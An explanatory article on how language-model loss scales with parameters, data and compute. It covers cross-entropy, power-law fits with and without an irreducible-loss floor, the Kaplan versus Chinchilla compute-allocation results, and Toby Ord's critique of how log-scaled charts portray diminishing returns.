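# How language-model loss and stored knowledge scale with model size, and why returns diminish

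## What are loss, model size and a power law?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. As developers have built larger models and trained them on more text, the errors in these probabilities have shrunk along smooth curves. Researchers fit equations called scaling laws to these curves, and developers use them to plan large, expensive training runs from small, cheap ones. The curves also flatten, so each further improvement of the same proportion takes a multiple of the resources the previous one took. In related work, researchers measure how much information a model can store and how that amount grows with the model's size.

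The word "law" in "scaling law" is a little strong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes scaling laws as empirical regularities that hold within a family of comparable models, where the architecture, data mixture and evaluation method stay much the same.

In the early 1990s, Shun-ichi Amari and other theorists predicted that a learning system's error would fall as a fixed power of the number of training examples. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported power laws of this kind in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, though error fell more slowly than the theory had predicted. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) then measured how model size, data and computation together affect the error of transformers, the network design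 behind most current language models.

### Loss: the price of a wrong guess

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Kaplan and colleagues used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It turned their 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one.

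The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For example, if the text is "the cat sat on the" and the model gives a probability of 0.25 to the next token, "mat", the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats. The nat is the unit for natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and the same loss is exactly 2 bits, because 0.25 is the probability of calling two coin tosses correctly. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

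A model that gives the right token a probability of 1 has a loss of zero on that token. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61 nats, and the loss rises without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, usually just called "the loss", and lower is better. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 4.61 nats and the average is 2.23. The third token accounts for more than two thirds of the total. A program that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats on any text.

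Losses per token are comparable only between models that share a tokenizer, because a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions to make. To compare several public model families, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, divided the total loss by the number of bytes of text (a byte is roughly one English letter). This change of unit alone makes their figures much smaller than per-token ones.

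The choice of text to measure loss on matters as much as the unit. A large enough model can reproduce passages from its training text word for word, so a low loss on those passages is little evidence that it predicts new text well. Researchers therefore keep some text out of training. The average loss on this held-out text is the validation loss. Kaplan and colleagues reserved 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens as a test set, and Hestness and colleagues made sure their validation sets shared no examples with any training set.

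A common exception is to use the training loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted their equations to this loss, smoothed over neighbouring steps. They argued that it is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text so long as the training run is shorter than the whole collection of text, because each passage is then new to the model when it is scored. Testing public models on new text is harder, since outsiders cannot be sure what was in the training text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues scored such models on web pages from a crawl of August 2026. That makes overlap with the training text less likely but does not rule it out, as new pages often quote old ones.

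### Parameters, training tokens and compute

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training changes them a little at a time so that the loss goes down. The size of a model usually means its number of parameters, N. For a standard transformer, Kaplan and colleagues give the approximation N ≈ 12 × (number of layers) × (width)², where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.47 billion parameters by this formula.

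The single number N is a crude but useful description of a network, because the network's shape has little effect on its loss. When Kaplan and colleagues held N fixed and varied the shape, the loss changed by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model.

The formula leaves out the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers at the input. Kaplan and colleagues excluded these because the trends looked cleaner without them, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters. The difference is small for large models but not for small ones. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling, lists this difference in counting among the reasons different teams have reached different conclusions.

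The second quantity is D, the number of tokens on which a model trains. The third is training compute, C, the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a dense transformer, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, the three are tied together by a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The factor of 6 comes from counting the operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as many operations, or 4N.

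To test their conclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. For Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two amounts of compute as equal, so the same compute can be divided very differently between model size and data.

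Hoffmann and colleagues compared the rule with a fuller count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The fuller count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the rule's estimate. For Gopher, their fuller count was 6.3 × 10²³, a quarter above the rule's estimate. Errors of this size hardly matter on a chart that spans many powers of ten. However, Li and colleagues warn that the rule may fail for models that process very long texts (128,000 tokens or more), because it omits some computation that grows with the length of the text.

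### Power laws and logarithmic axes

A power law is a relation of the form f(x) = a × x⁻ᵏ, where a sets the height of the curve and k sets how steeply it falls. Its distinguishing property is that multiplying x by a fixed number always multiplies f(x) by a fixed number. Multiplying x by 10, for example, multiplies f(x) by 10⁻ᵏ, whether x starts at one million or one trillion. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, every doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95.

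Two other relations are easy to confuse with a power law. In a log-linear relation, multiplying the input by a fixed factor changes the output by a fixed amount. In an exponential relation, adding a fixed amount to the input multiplies the output by a fixed factor. The numbers in the table are invented, and all three curves start at 8.

| Input | Power law: halves with each tenfold increase | Log-linear: falls by 2 with each tenfold increase | Exponential: halves with each further 10 units |
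|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0 | practically 0 |

The exponential column drops close to zero almost immediately. The log-linear column reaches zero at an input of 10,000 and would then turn negative. A loss can't be negative, so a log-linear fall can at most describe a loss over a limited range. The power law keeps falling but never reaches zero.

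The power-law column shows diminishing returns. The first halving takes 9 more units of input, the second 90, the third 900 and the fourth 9,000. Each halving also removes half as much as the one before, so the average gain per unit of input drops by a factor of 20 from one row to the next.

Even specialists use these terms loosely. Li and colleagues at one point call the power laws of Hestness and colleagues "exponential relationships". In a 2001 language study, Michele Banko and Eric Brill described the growth in required model size as "log-linear", and Hestness and colleagues later estimated that a power law with an exponent of about 0.72 fits it.

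Quantities that range from thousands to trillions are hard to read on an ordinary axis because the smaller values sit too close together. On an axis from 1 to 10,000, the inputs 1, 10 and 100 from the table would all fall in the first hundredth of the line. A logarithmic axis puts equal distances between equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

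On a chart with two such axes, called log-log, a power law is a straight line. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula shows why:

log f(x) = log a − k × log x

This is the equation of a line, with log x as the horizontal position, log f(x) as the height and −k as the slope. Each step in the table multiplies x by ten and halves f(x), so on logarithmic axes every step moves the same distance right and the same distance down. A log-linear relation gives a straight line when only the input axis is logarithmic, and an exponential relation does when only the output axis is. The straight line makes a power law easy to recognise and its exponent easy to read off, but it also makes it easy to overlook that each step requires a larger increase in x than the last.

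### Why the loss cannot reach zero

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues fitted pure power laws and saw no sign of the lines bending. They still expected the lines to bend eventually, because natural language has non-zero entropy. Entropy here means the average loss of an ideal predictor, which assigns every continuation its true probability.

Suppose that "heads" and "tails" follow the words "the coin came up" equally often, and nothing earlier in the text settles which it will be. The ideal predictor gives each a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69 nats every time. A model that gives "heads" 0.9 and "tails" 0.1 has a loss of 0.11 nats half of the time and 2.30 the other half, for an average of 1.20. No choice of probabilities gives an average loss below 0.69. Most text is less evenly balanced than a coin toss, but names, numbers, and a writer's choice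 among synonyms leave some of the same uncertainty.

The general statement is an exact identity, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out as follows:

loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. In the coin example, the entropy is 0.69 nats and the divergence is 0.51. A better model can reduce the divergence but not the entropy, which is a property of the text. The entropy does depend on how much of the text is available. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that additional preceding text never raises the entropy of the next token. For example, if an earlier paragraph has already reported that the coin landed heads, "heads" may be close to certain.

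Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, brought this floor into the fitted equations. They wrote the loss as a constant plus a power law and called the two parts the irreducible and the reducible loss. The reducible part also goes by the name of excess loss, meaning the loss minus the floor. For images they could estimate the constant. For language they could not, because even the largest models of the time were too far above it. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an equation with separate terms for size and data:

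L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for a finite amount of training. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated E at 1.69 nats per token.

Adding a floor to a power law makes its line curve on a log-log chart. Adding 2 to every entry in the power-law column of the table gives 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2.5. The ratio of each value to the one before is now 0.6, then 0.67, 0.75 and 0.83, so the line for the total loss bends towards the horizontal. Only the excess loss still follows a straight line.

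Nobody has observed the floor, E, directly. Researchers estimate it by fitting an equation, and it varies with the text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports 1.84 for a large collection of web pages and 1.69 for a more heavily filtered version of it. Reading E as the entropy of the text also requires assuming, as Henighan and colleagues do explicitly, that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would match the true probabilities exactly.

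A constant term in a fitted loss equation is weak evidence, on its own, that the data is truly unpredictable. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies a different kind of network, which learns to reconstruct its own input. A large enough network of this type can do so perfectly, so the researchers expected the loss to have no floor, but their equations fitted substantially worse without one. Natural text almost certainly has some entropy, but how much it has must be established separately.

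Measurements by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show how much the excess loss depends on the estimated floor. In Delphi, one of the public model families they scored, the loss fell by a third, from 0.665 nats per byte at 447 million parameters to 0.446 at 9.7 billion, though the larger model also trained on far more text. The excess loss above their central estimate of the floor, 0.317, fell by almost two thirds. But they consider floors from 0.260 to 0.334 plausible, so the excess loss of the largest Delphi model could be anywhere between 0.11 and 0.19 nats per byte. Zhao points out that an error in the floor can also distort the estimated slope, and therefore the exponent.

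## How much does the loss fall as a model grows?

Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling a language model's parameters lowered its loss by about 5%, and a tenfold increase lowered it by about 16%. In later fits that include a floor on the loss, a tenfold increase in parameters removes a little over half of the loss due to the model's limited size but doesn't change the other parts of the loss.

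### Three laws without a floor

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. To find out how the loss depends on parameters, data and compute, they used a different set-up for each, in which only that factor limited the model.

To measure the effect of parameter count, they trained models of many sizes on the full text collection until the loss had almost stopped falling. For data, they trained one model with about 700 million parameters on smaller and larger portions of the text, ending each run once the loss on the test text stopped improving. For compute, they compared many training runs and found the model size with the lowest loss at each amount of compute. They then corrected these results for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between parameter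 updates, because their fixed batch size had wasted some compute.

Each set of results followed a pure power law:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

In the third law, C is in petaflop-days, and one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The large constants change with the tokenizer, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to them. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.949, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 10^−0.076, or 0.839. The same arithmetic for all three laws gives:

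| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss per doubling | Fall in loss per tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1% | 16% | about 9,100 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6.4% | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3.4% | 11% | about 1 million times |

The last column is 2 to the power of 1 divided by the exponent, which for compute is 2²⁰, or about a million. With exponents this small, a slight change in the exponent makes a large difference to the increase needed to halve the loss. Before the correction for batch size, the compute exponent was 0.057, and at that value halving the loss would take about 190,000 times the compute.

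Such a halving is unlikely in practice. The parameter law gives a loss of 2.38 nats per token for a model with a billion parameters, and half of that is 1.19. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the loss would level off at about 1.7 nats or sooner. They based this on a point far beyond their data where two of their laws contradict each other. The factor of a million is better read as a measure of how shallow the curve is.

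Each law also assumes that nothing else is in short supply. If the amount of text stays fixed while the model grows, the loss eventually stops falling. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a joint equation for this case and found that the penalty for having too little text depends on the ratio N^0.74/D, so a model 8 times larger needs about 5 times as much text to avoid it. They also measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and other web pages from outside the training collection. The loss on this text was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell with model size at nearly the same rate.

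### The same question with a floor

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. To these runs they fitted the equation with a floor, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart and showed that these constants fit them poorly, mainly because of rounding and a fitting program that had stopped too early. Their own fit to the recovered points is:

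L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose that the supply of training text were unlimited. The last term would then vanish, and the loss would depend only on the number of parameters:

| Parameters | Parameter term (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Fall from the previous size (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 2.17 | |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 1.98 | 0.197 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 1.89 | 0.088 |
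| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 1.85 | 0.040 |

Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the parameter term by 10^−0.3478, or about 0.45, so each increase lowers the loss by less than half as much as the one before. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.197 nats. Going from 100 billion to 1 trillion adds 100 times as many parameters but lowers the loss by only 0.040 nats, so the gain per added parameter is about 500 times smaller.

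When the loss falls by 0.197 nats, the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token rises by about 22%. A fall of 0.040 nats corresponds to a rise of about 4%.

The three steps reduce the total loss by 9%, 4.5% and 2%. Under Kaplan and colleagues' parameter law, each step would reduce it by 16%.

The lower half of the table is less certain than its three decimal places suggest. The largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, so the figures for 100 billion and 1 trillion are extrapolations. Besiroglu and colleagues also give a standard error of 0.03 for the floor, about as large as the whole parameter term at a trillion parameters, so we can't tell from the fit how close to the floor such a model would be.

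In practice the text is limited too, and the data term can be larger than the parameter term. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected fit gives a parameter term of 0.081 nats and a data term of 0.075, for a total loss of 1.97. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens, the terms are 0.050 and 0.132, and the total is 2.00. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's larger size lowers its loss by 0.031 nats, but its smaller supply of text raises its loss by 0.057.

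Hoffmann and colleagues also measured both models' loss on the Pile, a large public collection of many kinds of text, and Chinchilla's was lower on every part. They caution that Chinchilla trained on more than four times as many tokens, so its training data is more likely to have included some of the test text.

### Dividing a compute budget

Since Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same compute, the obvious thing to ask is which division between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss. The fitted equation answers this with some calculus. The rule C = 6ND means that a model with N parameters can train on D = C/(6N) tokens. Substituting this into the equation gives the loss as a function of N alone:

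L = E + A × N^−α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N rises with C held fixed, the parameter term falls. The data term rises, because a larger model uses up the budget on fewer tokens. The lowest loss is where these two effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and multiplying through by N, gives:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At this point, making the model 1% larger would lower the parameter term by exactly as much as it would raise the data term. Solving for N and D gives the best size and the best amount of text for any budget:

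N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The condition for the lowest loss also keeps the parameter term and the data term in a fixed ratio of β to α. The excess loss is therefore a fixed multiple of A/N^α, and inserting the best N shows how it depends on compute:

L − E = constant × C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the corrected constants, the exponent is 0.3478 × 0.3658 / 0.7136, or about 0.178. Ten times the compute leaves 66% of the excess loss, and twice the compute leaves 88%.

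The best number of parameters grows as C^0.51 and the best number of tokens as C^0.49, so both should grow at nearly the same rate. For 5.76 × 10²³ operations, the budget Hoffmann and colleagues used for Gopher, the formulas give 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter. These parameter and token counts are almost the same as Chinchilla's. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the ratio of tokens to parameters varies as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). Because α and β are almost equal, the ratio hardly changes with the budget.

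Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as many tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both by about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters and normally shrinks during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for short and long runs. This made short training look less effective than it is, so adding parameters seemed more useful than adding text.

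### The cost of each halving

Halving the parameter term takes 2^(1/0.3478), or about 7.3, times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.3658), or about 6.7, times as many tokens. Halving the whole excess loss requires both, which takes about 49 times the compute because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

Starting from the best division of the Gopher budget, halving the excess loss from 0.157 to 0.079 nats takes a model with about 530 billion parameters, trained on 8.8 trillion tokens with 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The total loss falls only 4%, from 1.97 to 1.90. A second halving removes another 0.039 nats and takes another factor of 49 in compute, for about 3.9 trillion parameters and 59 trillion tokens. The two halvings together multiply the compute by about 2,400.

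The factor of 49 is an estimate. If both exponents are one standard error higher, it falls to 40, and if both are one standard error lower, it rises to about 61. With the exponents Hoffmann and colleagues originally published, it is about 90. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used Hoffmann and colleagues' smaller set of runs on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and required the two exponents to be equal. Its fit has exponents of 0.353 and a floor of about 1.87 nats, which gives a factor of 51. Halving the excess loss therefore probably takes some tens of times as much compute, if the equation has the right form.

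Under Kaplan and colleagues' compute law, halving the total loss takes about a million times the compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, a model with a loss of 1.97 nats can never halve it, because the loss cannot fall below 1.82 nats.

### Why 0.05 and 0.18 are not rival measurements

The compute exponents of 0.178 and 0.050 differ mostly because they describe different quantities. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 describes the total loss, while the exponent of 0.178 describes only the part above the floor. The floor doesn't shrink, so the total loss falls by a smaller percentage than the part above the floor.

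The two exponents can be compared by calculating how steeply the total loss falls under the corrected Chinchilla fit. At any given budget, the exponent for total loss is 0.178 multiplied by the share of that loss above the floor. At one petaflop-day, which is within the range of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the lowest excess loss is 0.76 nats out of a total of 2.57, or 29%. The total loss therefore falls with an exponent of about 0.052, very close to the 0.050 they measured. At the Gopher budget, only 8% of the loss lies above the floor, and the exponent drops to 0.014.

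Some of this agreement is luck. The two teams used different texts and tokenizers, and at a thousandth of a petaflop-day the same calculation gives an exponent of about 0.105. If the corrected fit held at such small budgets, Kaplan and colleagues should have seen their line bend, but they saw no bend. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the mismatch to Kaplan's team leaving out embedding parameters, which make up a large part of a small model, and using many small models. Their equation also lacked a floor, which added to the difference in the exponents. The paper recommends counting all parameters and including a floor when fitting loss against compute.

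Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its researchers used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute to predict its final loss on a collection of computer code. OpenAI published the chart but not the constants. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recovered the points from the chart and fitted them both with and without a floor. Without a floor, the exponent was 0.067 and the R² was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. With a floor of 0.92 bits per word, the exponent was 0.120 and the curve followed the points far more closely, with an R² of 0.9999. Taken at face value, the first fit means that halving the total loss would take about 31,000 times the compute, while the second means that halving the loss above the floor would take about 320 times.

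The same happens with fits against model size. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) examined six models from Pythia, a family of public models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor changed the size exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the average squared error of the fit almost ten times larger.

This also explains why so many older papers report similar exponents. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* surveys published compute exponents and finds that nearly all fits without a floor give about 0.05. This agreement is weaker evidence for a universal exponent than it appears, because the fitted value depends on how far above the floor the models were. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) accordingly treats the straight-line law as an approximation valid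 only far above the floor.

It is better to include a floor, though *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lists the choice of irreducible loss among the main sources of uncertainty in its extrapolations, ahead of the fitting procedure. An equation that fits the data well may still predict poorly outside it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla equation on larger runs than those it was fitted to and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

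### Are the exponents always the same?

When the fits include a floor, the exponents for parameters and data come out close to 1/3. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents of present-day language models are fixed at 1/3 for data, 1/3 for parameters and 1/6 for compute. They argue that changing the text, the network's design or the training method alters only the coefficients, which are A and B in the Chinchilla equation.

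The exponent for parameters follows from the claims that one part of the loss is inversely proportional to a network's width and another part to its depth. A transformer has about 12 × depth × width² parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of either, so both parts of the loss fall as N^(−1/3). Setting both α and β to 1/3 in αβ/(α+β) gives an exponent of 1/6 for compute. On this account, halving the excess loss takes 8 times the parameters, 8 times the tokens and 64 times the compute.

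Liu and Gore checked these values against three families of models. They fitted the exponent for training time in four Pythia models and got values from 0.31 to 0.37. For the recovered Chinchilla points and for Farseer, a more recent and separately trained family, they fixed the exponents in advance and found that the resulting curves matched the measurements well. The independent fit by Besiroglu and colleagues is also compatible with these values, since both of its exponents are within two standard errors of 1/3.

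The agreement is respectable, but the test is not demanding, because a curve with fixed exponents and free coefficients can closely follow a limited range of data even if the true exponents are somewhat different. Liu and Gore left out Chinchilla runs with very little training, and they acknowledge that Pythia covers too narrow a range of sizes to show much about width and depth. They present universality as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

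*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) reports a similar result for seven optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. With the settings tuned for each amount of data D, the loss fell as D^(−1/3) for all seven, and only the coefficient differed. The experiment trained a single-layer model to copy the answers of another model, which is quite different from training a real language model.

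*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that produce text by gradually filling in a whole passage, instead of adding one token at a time. Their exponents were similar to those of ordinary language models, but their coefficients differed. The best split of a compute budget used 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data than under the Chinchilla rule, with a correspondingly smaller model.

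*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* directly challenges this account. It holds that the data exponent depends on measurable properties of the text, such as how quickly the connection between two words weakens with distance. For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, those measurements predict an exponent of about 0.18, which is consistent with the results from models the researchers trained on the stories. Liu and Gore suggest that exponents this low belong to an early stage of training, when a model still spreads its probabilities widely, and that the loss later falls more steeply, with an exponent near 1/3. If so, both accounts could be right about different stages, but nobody has yet shown where a large model moves from one stage to the other.

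The hypothesis matters to developers because a slightly lower coefficient saves a lot of compute. With a compute exponent of 1/6, a method that lowers the coefficient by 10% reaches the same loss with 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the compute. Liu and Gore give the optimiser Muon as an example, since it appears to speed up training by a constant factor while leaving the exponent about the same. The same proportion of compute is saved at every scale, but halving the excess loss would still take 64 times as much compute.

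## What do logarithmic axes show, and what do they hide?

For models with 1 billion, 10 billion, 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters and unlimited text, the corrected Chinchilla fit gives losses of 2.17, 1.98, 1.89 and 1.85 nats per token. Depending on the axes, this curve looks like a sudden drop followed by almost no change, or like a steadily falling straight line. Both charts are accurate, but they are useful for answering different questions.

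### One curve on four sets of axes

Suppose each chart just fits its curve, which runs from the top left corner to the bottom right. The table shows the share of the chart's width and height that each tenfold increase in parameters takes up.

| Axes | 1 to 10 billion | 10 to 100 billion | 100 billion to 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both linear | 0.9% of width, 61% of height | 9% of width, 27% of height | 90% of width, 12% of height |
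| Logarithmic size, linear loss | 33% of width, 61% of height | 33% of width, 27% of height | 33% of width, 12% of height |
| Log-log, total loss | 33% of width, 59% of height | 33% of width, 28% of height | 33% of width, 13% of height |
| Log-log, excess loss | 33% of width, 33% of height | 33% of width, 33% of height | 33% of width, 33% of height |

With two linear axes, about 61% of the fall in loss occurs in the first 1% of the chart's width. This is the right chart for judging the return on each added parameter, because equal horizontal distances represent equal numbers of parameters. It is a poor chart for checking the fit against measurements, because the largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, so every measured point would be in the first 2% of the width.

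A logarithmic size axis gives each tenfold increase the same width, which makes the three drops of 0.197, 0.088 and 0.040 nats easy to compare. Someone deciding whether to pay for the next tenfold increase can read its benefit from this chart. The loss curve flattens, whereas a log-linear relation would appear as a straight line.

Making the loss axis logarithmic as well changes the chart very little, because the total loss falls by only 15% over the whole range, and a logarithmic axis is almost linear over such a short range. The log-log chart is still a useful test for a pure power law, which would have the same slope everywhere. Here the slope flattens from −0.041 over the first tenfold increase to −0.020 and then −0.009, as the loss approaches its floor.

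The line becomes straight only when the vertical axis shows the excess loss. Its slope is then a constant −0.35, so a reader can take the exponent directly from the chart. But the line's shape is very sensitive to the floor the researcher chooses to subtract. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of their floor at 0.03 nats. If their central estimate is exactly right but a researcher subtracts a floor that is 0.03 nats too low, the apparent excess loss falls to 49%, 54% and 61% of its previous value over the three steps, and the line flattens. If the floor is 0.03 nats too high, the figures are 40%, 32% and 6%, and the line drops steeply at the end.

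### Toby Ord's case against the charts

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the best-known scaling charts make a very poor return on compute look like a good one. He starts with Kaplan and colleagues' three log-log charts of loss against compute, data and parameters. Each chart's axes span only the range of the data, so the line runs from one corner to the opposite one. Any falling power law would do the same on such axes, whether its exponent was 0.05 or 5. The reader therefore has to check the numbers on the axes to know how quickly loss falls.

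On the compute chart, compute rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ petaflop-days as the loss falls from about 6 to about 3. This millionfold increase for one halving of the loss matches Kaplan and colleagues' compute law. If a factor of ten took up the same length on both axes, a line with that law's exponent would drop 1 centimetre for every 20 centimetres across, an angle of less than 3 degrees.

Ord then rewrites the law to show what a given accuracy requires. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. The compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as roughly the 13th and the amount of data as roughly the 11th. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as a fixed power of its size, but Ord points out that those powers are rarely higher than 3.

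His second essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), is about a different type of chart. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used in training, and the other against the compute used in answering. Both had a linear axis for accuracy and a logarithmic axis for compute, and in both the points rose in roughly a straight line.

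Ord calls this a log-x chart. A straight line on it shows a log-linear relation, in which equal gains in percentage points require equal multiples of compute. He contrasts it with the chart of Moore's law, which plots the number of transistors on a chip on a logarithmic vertical axis and so makes exponential growth look steady. A logarithmic horizontal axis has the opposite effect, making progress look steady even though it requires exponentially more compute.

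The o1 chart also had no numbers on its compute axis. A reader could see that compute had to multiply, but not by how much, so a gain of 20 percentage points might have required 3 times the compute or 300 times.

Even with numbers on the axes, a straight line on a log-x chart is weak evidence of a clever method. Ord compares o1 with *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Bradley Brown and colleagues ran models up to thousands of times on the same problem and kept the best answer. This brute-force method also produced nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80% of problems solved. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but finds little in the chart to confirm it.

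He also complains about the results of OpenAI's next model, o3, on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that most people find easy. The o3 runs scored 76% and 88%, while the best o1 run scored 32%. However, the cheaper o3 run used over 10 times as much compute as the cheapest o1 run, and the more expensive one used over 1,000 times as much. The more expensive run cost about $3,000 per task, for work that an untrained person would do for about $3. No o3 run cost the same as any o1 run, so the chart can't be used to compare the two models directly. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this test.

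Ord's objection to the comparison is sound, but he overestimated how long the high cost would last. He expected from past trends that a thousandfold fall in cost would take about five years. By July 2026, a year and a half after his essay, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per task. A log-x chart shows what a result costs at one moment, but not how quickly that cost will fall.

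### How much depends on the measure of quality

Ord's arithmetic is right, but the reciprocal of total loss is only one possible measure of quality. Loss is a logarithm, so how much halving it improves the model's predictions depends on the starting loss. When the loss falls from 6 to 3 nats, the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 0.25% to 5%. The same millionfold increase in compute therefore doubles quality on Ord's measure but multiplies it by 20 when quality is measured by this average probability.

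Subtracting the floor makes a bigger difference. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, halving the excess loss (the loss above the floor) takes about 49 times the compute. If accuracy means the reciprocal of the excess loss, the compute required grows as about the 5.6th power of accuracy, not the 20th. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that each halving of the "error that's remaining" takes a million times as much compute. Many listeners would take that to mean the error a better model could still remove, for which a million is far too high.

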